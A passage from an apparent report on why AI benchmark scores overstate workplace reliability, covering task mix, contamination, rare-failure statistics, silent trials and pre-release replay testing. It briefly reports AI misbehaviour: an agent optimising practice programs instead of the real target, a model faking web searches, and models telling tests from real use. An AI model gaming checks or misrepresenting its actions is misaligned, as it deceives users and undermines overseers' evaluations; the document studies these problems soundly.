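| Developers aimed their training at the test | Small changes to the tasks lower the score |
| Users have a different mix of tasks | Reweighting the scores to match users' work removes the gap |
| Averages hide variation | Results differ widely between runs, places or groups of people |
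| The test left out conditions of the job | Adding those conditions lowers the score |
| Information gets lost between person and machine | A person using the system does worse than the system alone |
| Errors and checking are expensive | The lag is short where checking is cheap, even if the system often fails |

### Tests that measure something else

Many benchmarks have doubtful construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. 16% used statistics to check whether differences between models could be due to chance. One of the review's examples is a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it is a poor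 guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from studies that kept the output the same and changed only how people judged it. The maintainers in METR's study accepted far fewer AI patches than human ones, though all had passed the same kind of tests. Translators had no clear preference between Microsoft's translations and a professional's when they read single sentences, but they preferred the professional's when they read whole articles. A different mix of tasks can't explain either result, because the tasks were the same.

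The claim that benchmarks measure the wrong thing can explain almost any case in which a high-scoring system disappoints. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify beforehand which part of the job the benchmark omits. The claim does correctly predict a short lag for hurricane track forecasting, where the test is nearly the same as the job.

Two benchmark designers disagree about how much of the gap better tests would close. In a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham says he thinks a high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was always good evidence that a model could answer self-contained science questions, and that people were wrong to expect more from it. If so, designers can largely solve the problem by choosing tasks that people care about in themselves. Tom Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have predicted much larger economic effects from a model that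 got half of the GPQA questions right. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, in which case even designers' more realistic tests will keep overstating how useful the systems are.

### Training aimed at the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. Scores fell by 13.3 percentage points in one comparison and 15.8 in the other, where Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%. That drop is serious for anyone who relied on the higher figure, but the model kept about four fifths of its score. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder as well as less familiar.

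Overlap between training and test data has a less certain effect on comparisons between models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the overlap does not affect every model equally, and that inflated scores do not necessarily change the ranking.

A benchmark can also become less useful without any leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which a task best separates the leading systems when its difficulty is close to their ability. As systems improve, the easy tasks stop distinguishing between them. The best model fails only 25 of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so faulty tests and remembered answers can strongly affect which model leads.

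Contamination explains little of the lag outside programming. The Oxford trial used newly written scenarios, and the models still named a relevant condition in nearly all of them when tested alone. Even in programming, memorization is a poor explanation for METR's result. A model that had memorized the original fix should have written something close to what the maintainers had already merged, which they would have been more likely to accept.

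### A different mix of tasks

Even if every score on a benchmark is accurate, a user can get much worse results than the average suggests. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to four areas, in which a system scores 95, 95, 95 and 55. The average is 85. A user who has 55% of their work in the weak area and 15% in each of the others would get

0.45 × 95 + 0.55 × 55 = 73.

This user sees the system fail on 27% of tasks instead of 15%. A user with only 5% of their work in the weak area would see it fail on 7%.

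Benchmarks for AI agents cover a very different mix of work from the economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to US occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and law 0.3%, although 88% of the work in management and 70% in law is digital. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour fields where they can easily write instructions and verify answers.

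Reweighting would remove some of the gaps in the earlier studies. A hospital that needs Haitian Creole should look at results for that language, and a team with mostly easy repairs can largely ignore a model's score on the hardest FrontierCode tasks. But reweighting cannot remove a gap on identical tasks, as in METR's study of patches or the Oxford trial.

### The model of artificial jagged intelligence

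In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) gives a reason to expect a user's mix of tasks to be harder than the benchmark's, though it could in principle be easier. A "jagged" system does very well on one task and fails on another that looks similar.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the system has the correct answer only at scattered points. For a task between two of these points, it estimates the answer from the answers at those two points. Gans assumes that the true answer changes along the line like a random walk (Brownian motion), so the estimate is least certain in the middle of a gap. At a fraction *t* of the way across a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is *Xt*(1 − *t*), which averages *X*/6 over the whole gap.

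Suppose a benchmark samples each gap once, while users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. The benchmark's expected error is one sixth of the average gap. Users, however, land in a gap in proportion to its length, so more of their tasks fall in the long gaps, where errors are also larger. Their expected error is

error on the benchmark × (1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean.

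If four gaps have lengths 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average gap is 2 and the expected error on the benchmark is 2/6, or 0.33. Five eighths of users' tasks fall in the long gap, so the average gap users encounter is (1² + 1² + 1² + 5²)/8, or 3.5. Their expected error is 3.5/6, or 0.58, which is 1.75 times the benchmark's. The gap lengths have a variance of 3 and a mean of 2, so CV² is 3/4 and the formula gives the same factor. The factor would be 1 if all the gaps were equal and 2 if the known points were scattered completely at random.

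General improvement doesn't change the factor of 1.75 between users' error and the benchmark's. If a developer doubles the number of known points in the same pattern, every gap halves, and so do both errors. To lower the factor, the developer has to add points in the long gap. One new point in the middle of that gap cuts users' expected error by 45%, while one in the middle of a short gap cuts it by less than 2%. The benchmark error falls by 20% either way, so a developer who looks only at the score has no reason to prefer the long gap.

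The exact factor depends on several strong assumptions:

- **Tasks lie along a line.** Real tasks differ in many ways at once. Gans expects users to land disproportionately in large unknown regions there too, but says the factor "need not carry over verbatim".
- **Answers vary like a random walk.** In arithmetic, for example, one rule covers a huge range of tasks, and a system that has learned it can be right far from any example it has seen.
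- **Users cannot tell where the system is weak.** If users in the example learned to keep to the three short gaps, their expected error would be 0.17, half the benchmark's, though they would have to do five eighths of their work without the system.
- **Tasks are spread evenly.** People may use a system most for the work it does best, such as programming.
- **The benchmark samples every gap once.** The organisers of the 2025 translation competition deliberately chose hard texts, which can make a system look worse than it would on ordinary ones.

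Gans (2026) states a more general condition in the US National Bureau of Economic Research version of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Each organisation therefore has to find out whether its own losses are higher or lower than the benchmark's. Gans recommends that developers publish scores by category so that organisations can reweight them to match their own tasks.

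Gans does not estimate the gaps in any real system, but the model's prediction about general improvement can be compared, very roughly, with the imaging studies. The combined pneumonia model of 2018 fell 0.069 short of a perfect AUC at its own hospitals and 0.185 short in Indiana, 2.7 times as far. For RADAR, the shortfalls were 0.087 and about 0.105, a ratio of 1.2, so the ratio is not fixed. But RADAR's developers had designed its training to prevent shortcuts, which is closer to working on a long gap than to general improvement.

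### Hidden variation and missing conditions

An average can hide differences between tasks even when the mix of tasks is right. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on some of METR's tasks and failed in every run on others of similar length. Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a health-care system that used patients' costs to measure how ill they were and enrolled too few Black patients as a result.

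Uneven failures explain well why a system's mistakes surprise people, but they explain less well why its average success rate is low. If a system succeeds on 90% of a hospital's cases, uneven failures make it harder to use safely, but they don't lower its success rate to 60%. The rate would fall only if the work itself differed from the test in some way.

One such difference is the organisation around the task. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) describes a personnel officer who has to determine employees' official service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources conflict, and some information is confidential. By contrast, an engineer who solves a difficult problem from a complete specification faces little of this organisational difficulty.

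Only 118 of the 522 prominent benchmarks that Barres and colleagues examined claim to include any of the six organisational conditions they consider. Benchmarks in which authority matters usually represent it as a written policy, and almost no benchmarks include work with colleagues. Two of the four authors work for Mercor, which develops benchmarks of professional work and could benefit from demand for more elaborate ones.

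Experiments suggest that working conditions explain only part of the gap. Agents in WorkWorlds did somewhat worse when they had to find their own materials, but agents in SWE-CoWork completed no more assignments when they received all the requirements at the start. Physical conditions can have a larger effect, as in the Thai clinics where Google's system often rejected eye photographs.

### Losses between person and machine

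Both the Oxford trial and the 2024 trial of US physicians found that people using a model did much worse than the model alone. Because the cases were the same with and without a person, the best explanation for these results is that the gap comes from how people and models work together.

However, people do not always make the result worse. Swedish radiologists found more breast cancers with AI than without it, but they were experts and had rules about when to look at the software's marks. The loss therefore depends on who uses a system and how they use it, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. This loss can't explain delays in autonomous driving, where no person has to interpret the output.

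### Mathematics and the cost of checking

A system that often fails can still be useful if finding its failures costs little. Gans shows that it is worth finding out how reliable a system is on each task when doing so costs less than the losses it prevents, and that human review is most valuable when the system is almost good enough to use without it.

Mathematics is a good test because computers can check proofs. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that in July 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, with 35 of 42 points. Willison (2026) reports that by August 2026 an internal version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade.

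OpenAI published versions of the proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check everything. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the start-up Axiom uses Lean. Researchers give its system a problem in ordinary language. The system translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, a separate checker verifies every step, and mathematicians then write the accompanying explanation. In some cases the system has proved an open research problem in about 24 hours.

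Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems and correctly proves 20. If a specialist needs 40 hours to check each attempt, finding the 20 proofs takes 40,000 hours, or 2,000 hours per correct proof. A specialist who mistakenly accepted 5% of the false proofs would also approve 49 of them, so most of the accepted results would be wrong. A computer can easily reject the 980 failures, so a 2% success rate is good enough.

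Willison notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve. The model's general ability is hard to judge without that number, but the ten proofs are no weaker for it. The number of failures would be essential for judging a system that diagnoses patients.

Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. People have to do more when there is no formal check. OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of research problems, and for some of the problems people used their judgment to choose the best of a few attempts.

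AI systems progressed from olympiad problems to open problems in about a year. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a student can find within hours, while specialists had failed for years to solve the open ones. If poor construct validity always produced a long lag, mathematics should have had one. The ease of checking answers is a good explanation for the short lag, but mathematics is also unusually simple in other ways. The problem is fully stated, and there are no patients, colleagues or licences. Models also became much more capable during that year.

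Programming helps to separate these possibilities, because tests check code almost as easily as Lean checks proofs. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR developed together, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but can compare its version's output with the original's any number of times. Adamczewski says models have rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Yet METR's maintainers rejected most of the AI patches that had passed their tests. Unlike a proof checker, which covers nearly everything that makes a proof correct, software tests cover only part of what makes a change acceptable. Easy checking therefore shortens the lag only if the check covers what the job requires.

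### How much of the delay is institutional

Some people think many systems are already good enough, and that most of the delay comes from rules, habits and the time organisations take to change. Burnham argues that even if AI had stopped improving at GPT-4's level, people would have needed a long time to work out how to use it everywhere. If this view is right, long delays should continue after a system has proved reliable, and use should grow when rules or workplaces change, even without a better model.

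Breast screening partly fits this pattern, since much of its lag was due to collecting evidence about software that was already good enough. Even a reliable system may then face insurance and licensing obstacles. In software development, much faster coding led to few extra releases, largely because people still had to do the other steps.

Institutional barriers account for much less of the gap in fields that had few of them. Anyone could use a chatbot for medical advice or legal research, and many people did before there was good evidence that it worked. One result was court filings with invented citations. Removing barriers earlier would have led to unsupervised use sooner in these fields, but it would not have made the systems reliable.

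The institutional view therefore explains the date of unsupervised use much better than the date of field evidence. It also overlaps with the argument about missing conditions. A rule that requires a doctor's signature delays adoption, but knowing whom to ask for approval is part of many jobs, and Barres and colleagues treat it as an ability that an agent may lack. An employer who removes an unnecessary approval step makes the work easier for both people and AI.

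### Whether better models will close the gap

If better models alone will close the gap, scores on a fixed sample of real work should rise from one model to the next. Results on the Remote Labor Index fit this prediction, since much of the rise in the top score from 2.5% to 41.3% came from better models.

Gans's fixed factor is not a strong objection to this view either, because jobs usually require the failure rate to be below a set level. Suppose the failure rate for users were always 1.75 times the rate on the benchmark. If the benchmark rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, the rate for users would fall from 17.5% to 0.175%, which would satisfy many employers.

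The evidence that the gap will close "unaided" is weaker. Consistency has improved less than average accuracy, and a model with more medical knowledge can still give a correct answer that its user ignores. Better models may learn to ask for missing facts, but in Google's study of Fitbit users, a standard list of questions worked about as well as questions the model chose.

Greater ability also doesn't remove the need for evidence about rare failures. A driverless car, for example, has to drive millions of miles to show that it seldom causes serious injuries. If its maker replaces the software halfway through, someone has to decide how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence.

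## Predicting reliability before deployment

Developers and buyers usually have to decide whether to use an AI system before anyone has a record of how it performs at work. They need tests with predictive validity, meaning that the scores forecast later performance in use. To find out whether a test has it, someone must write down a forecast, wait until the system is in use, and compare the forecast with how the system performs. Tests on past storms predicted the hurricane model's live accuracy well, while exam questions and simulated patients failed to predict how people in the Oxford trial would do with a chatbot.

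A test can rank systems correctly and still give inaccurate estimates of how often each one fails. The ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two coding assistants, but a company that wants to stop checking the output needs the failure rate, which is much harder to forecast, especially if failures are rare.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

The 3/*n* rule for flawless records follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a flawless test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

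(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 47,000 cases.

Most benchmarks are far too small for this. The table shows how many failures per 1,000 jobs a perfect score would leave possible, even if the tasks were a random sample of real work:

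| Benchmark | Tasks | Failures per 1,000 jobs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, sound airline tasks | 26 | 109 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6 |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 2 |

An airline's AI system could pass all 500 test cases and still get six of the airline's 1,000 daily refunds wrong.

Testers can't solve the problem by running the same tasks many times, because agents often fail the same task repeatedly. If an agent completes 300 tasks 100 times each without a failure, the 30,000 runs show only that fewer than about 1% of tasks are of a kind the agent gets wrong. The test cases must also come from the work the agent will do. A test made of deliberately hard cases, like the texts in the 2025 translation competition, gives a failure rate that doesn't apply to ordinary cases.

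A test this strict also rejects good systems. A system that fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would average about three failures in 30,000 cases and have only a 5% chance of having none. To have a 90% chance of passing without a failure, a system would need a failure rate of only about 1 in 285,000. Allowing a few failures would reject fewer good systems, but the tester would need a larger sample.

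### The chance of a new kind of failure

Developers can fix or at least plan for a failure they have seen, so they may worry more about kinds they have not seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare estimating the chance of a new kind of failure to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of observations that belong to a kind seen exactly once. If 80 of 1,000 test sessions each showed a kind of failure that appeared in no other session, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 8%.

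A developer who recalculates this figure after every session and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop too early because of luck. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of people using coding agents. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30 sessions without a failure would have been enough, but new kinds of failure kept appearing.

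An AI model can do much of the checking, but the agent then has to complete more sessions. When Li and colleagues let a model label the sessions and checked only a sample of its labels, the number of sessions that needed a full check fell from 3,045 to 896. Because the model's labels were uncertain, however, the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

The method counts kinds of failure without weighting them by severity, so a deleted database counts the same as a badly named file. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

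### Hidden cases in OWE-Bench

Even a large sample is a poor guide to cases that differ from the ones in it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for agents that do engineering work. Its 26 tasks include designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and rebuilding machine parts from drawings. The agent has 4 to 18 hours and receives some cases to guide its work. A grader then scores the finished work on hidden cases of the sort an engineer would expect from the task description. A score of 0 means the work is no better than the solution the agent started with, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

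On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, 14 models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. The three strongest models averaged 64 on the provided cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues also had each model forecast both scores from the log of its run. The models predicted a gap of 5.5 points, about a third of the real one. Their ranges for the hidden score, which should have contained it 80% of the time, did so in 55% of runs.

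The size of the gap depended on how the hidden cases were chosen:

| Relation between provided and hidden cases | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 |
| Provided cases came with their answers | 20.9 |
| Hidden cases differed by design | 23.8 |

On five of the nine tasks in the top row, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The high average in the bottom row comes mostly from two tasks, detecting faults in unfamiliar machines and filling in cloud-covered parts of satellite images from new regions. Scores on those tasks were 67 to 70 points lower on the hidden cases, while the agents expected a gap of only 15 to 18 points. Without these two tasks, the average in the bottom row would be 9.0, so a difference between the cases doesn't always produce a large gap.

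In software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every provided check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, it sped up the practice programs instead of MicroPython itself. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour and told some of them to test every change against the provided cases. Those told to test scored no better than those given a neutral instruction, because they were still checking against the same cases.

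The provided cases were much better for ranking the 14 models, putting them in almost the same order as the hidden cases did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had a gap of 35 points and ranked fifth on the provided cases but eighth on the hidden ones. A buyer could therefore use a vendor's scores to make a shortlist, but should test the shortlisted systems on cases the vendor has never seen, including some from any new site, period or group of customers the system will have to handle.

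Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models already did well, so the gap may be smaller in routine engineering. The hidden cases are also part of a test rather than actual use. OWE-Bench shows that agents judge their own work poorly, but it doesn't measure how well its scores predict performance in a company.

### Capability profiles

A capability profile is meant to predict how a system will do on unfamiliar tasks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. If we know the jumper can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three. Knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts is much less useful, because we don't know how high the bars were, and a benchmark score has the same limitation.

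*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method called ADeLe, which works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Most of the scales describe an ability the question demands. GPT-4o also rates how hard the answer is to guess.
2. Each AI model answers the questions, and the researchers record which ones it gets right.
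3. The researchers train a separate statistical predictor for each model. It takes the ratings of a new question and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly.

The researchers used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and 15 models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. They measured the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Using a model's average score as the prediction gives every question the same chance of success, so the AUC is 0.5.

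| Questions to predict | All 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. But even for the strongest model, the AUC was 0.71, which means that when the predictor compared a success with a failure, it rated the failure as more likely to succeed 29% of the time. The researchers think the predictions were weaker on new benchmarks mainly because the training questions covered too few combinations of demands. There were also too few questions that were hard for the best models. If so, predictions for today's models will need more varied and much harder questions. *Nature* published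 the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

Prunty and colleagues extended the method to jobs. They asked 410 employees to choose their most important activities and divide 100 points among the abilities each activity requires. They also estimated the abilities of six AI systems from benchmark questions. They scored each system's suitability for an activity as the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by the employees' points. A serious weakness lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average.

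To check the estimates, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 AI systems with known abilities. The method recovered the systems' relative strengths and weaknesses with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulation relied on the same assumptions about how abilities combine as the method did, so it could not test whether those assumptions hold for real systems. The suitability scores are also only relative, so they can show that one system fits an activity better than another, but not whether it would succeed 60% or 99% of the time.

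Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and had the highest average ability, so a buyer choosing among the six systems would have made the same choice from a single overall score. The profiles may be more useful for deciding which tasks to try first. Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose pilot projects, not to replace pilots. Neither they nor the ADeLe team compared their predictions with results at work. Both studies also relied mainly on text questions, which leave out much of what agents do, such as using tools and recovering from mistakes over many hours.

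### Silent trials and staged deployment

Medical researchers increasingly recommend introducing AI in stages, so that hospitals rely less on prediction and more on observation as the risk grows. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out such a route. After developing a system, researchers would:

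1. test it on stored data from other places and periods;
2. run it silently on live cases, without showing its output to staff;
3. let a few clinicians use it, and study how they respond;
4. run a randomised trial against ordinary care;
5. monitor it after deployment.

Each stage can reveal problems that the earlier ones can't. Stored data are already complete, for instance, while a live system may have to work with a missing blood test. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial also shows whether the system is fast enough and whether it would raise too many alerts. A silent trial led the British team to reset the threshold of Google's mammography system.

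*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent trial of a system that reads clinical notes to find immune-related side effects of treatment, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. From May to July 2025, the system processed 884 new notes in near real time. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed events and false alarms, was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.71 for lung inflammation to 0.81 for thyroid inflammation. The system had done better on older notes, and the researchers attribute the drop to changes in how clinicians wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

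The system's severity grades matched human review for only 62% of the notes. A hospital might reasonably use such a system to find notes for a clinician to read, but not to grade side effects without review. The silent trial showed this before anyone's care depended on the system.

A silent trial can't show whether staff will follow good advice or notice bad advice. At Penda's clinics, officers fully followed only a fifth of the most serious alerts, which a silent trial could not have revealed. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent trials also can't directly show whether a system saves time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found large differences in how researchers define and report these trials, and no formal guidance for them. A buyer should therefore ask what a silent trial measured and who checked the results.

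*Validation is not enough*, a study of AI systems in clinical use, separates the first six months after deployment from later use because workflows and data feeds take time to settle. A hospital that monitored a system only for its first few months could mistake start-up problems for a permanent fault, or miss a later decline.

Silent trials are harder to run with agents than with systems that only give advice. An agent can't issue a refund without affecting the customer, and if it only proposes the refund, nobody sees how it would have handled the customer's reply. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends following the silent stage with a pilot in which people must approve the agent's actions, the agent has limited permissions, and staff have a tested way to keep working without it.

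### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a faster method, which OpenAI tested against results from actual use. The team took de-identified conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After OpenAI released the new model, the same grader checked real conversations with it, so the team could compare the forecast with the outcome.

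The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's older tests, which used prompts that had made previous models misbehave. For prohibited content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the older tests did so in 7 (54%). Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

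The replays compared less favourably with a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but not more accurate on average. Of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer for 8. Replays are therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

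The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software that served real users. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

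The team knew the outcomes when it made every forecast except those for GPT-5.4. It revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the results, and later corrected mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. The evidence that the forecasts are accurate is promising, but most of it still comes from one company's analysis of its own past releases.

Replays are also harder for a model to distinguish from real use than ordinary tests are. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. The rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

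People outside OpenAI can use the method too, though less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

For agents, Williams and colleagues had a second AI model imitate the files and services the agent would use. When this model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time, an AI judge did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but the team has not yet shown that it produces accurate forecasts for agents.

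The study forecast misbehaviour rather than whether the model did the user's task well. A company could adapt the method by replaying last quarter's customer requests and grading the new model's answers against the company's own standard. The method would still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

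### When the model changes before the trial ends

The most convincing evidence takes the longest to collect. The Swedish screening trial took almost five years, while AI companies now replace their leading models several times a year. Even silent trials can be slow if failures are rare. At 884 notes every three months, the trial of the side-effect system would need about eight and a half years to reach 30,000 notes. Collecting notes 34 times as fast would shorten this to three months, but only if enough clinicians were available to check them.

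Cost is a further obstacle. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on clinical AI, describes randomised trials as expensive and recommends first making the most of existing data and silent trials. Long agent tasks are expensive even without patients or clinicians. One attempt at an OWE-Bench task by Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $105 in model use, so 30,000 attempts would cost more than $3 million, excluding the cost of checking the work. Replaying a single reply costs far less, and a developer can repeat the whole test for each new model.

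A hospital or company can keep the version it tested and turn down updates. The test results then stay valid as long as its cases stay similar, but it gives up any improvements. This is easier to justify for a system that reads mammograms, which does one stable task, than for a coding agent, since a far better version may be available within months.

If the organisation accepts updates, it has to decide how much testing to repeat. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering revalidation after any change to the model, its instructions or its permissions. Repeating every stage after each change would be impractical, but an archive of checked cases can greatly reduce the work. Suppose a hospital has checked the old version's answers on 30,000 cases, and the new version gives a different answer on 2% of them. Staff then need to check only the 600 changed answers to calculate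 the new version's failure rate on the whole archive.

This works well for systems that choose from a few possible answers, such as whether to recall a patient. It is much harder for agents, which can do a task correctly in many ways. The archive also has to stay representative of current work. It can't show how staff will react to the new version, so if the update changes how the system presents its advice, the hospital should repeat the stage in which clinicians use it, even if every answer stays the same.
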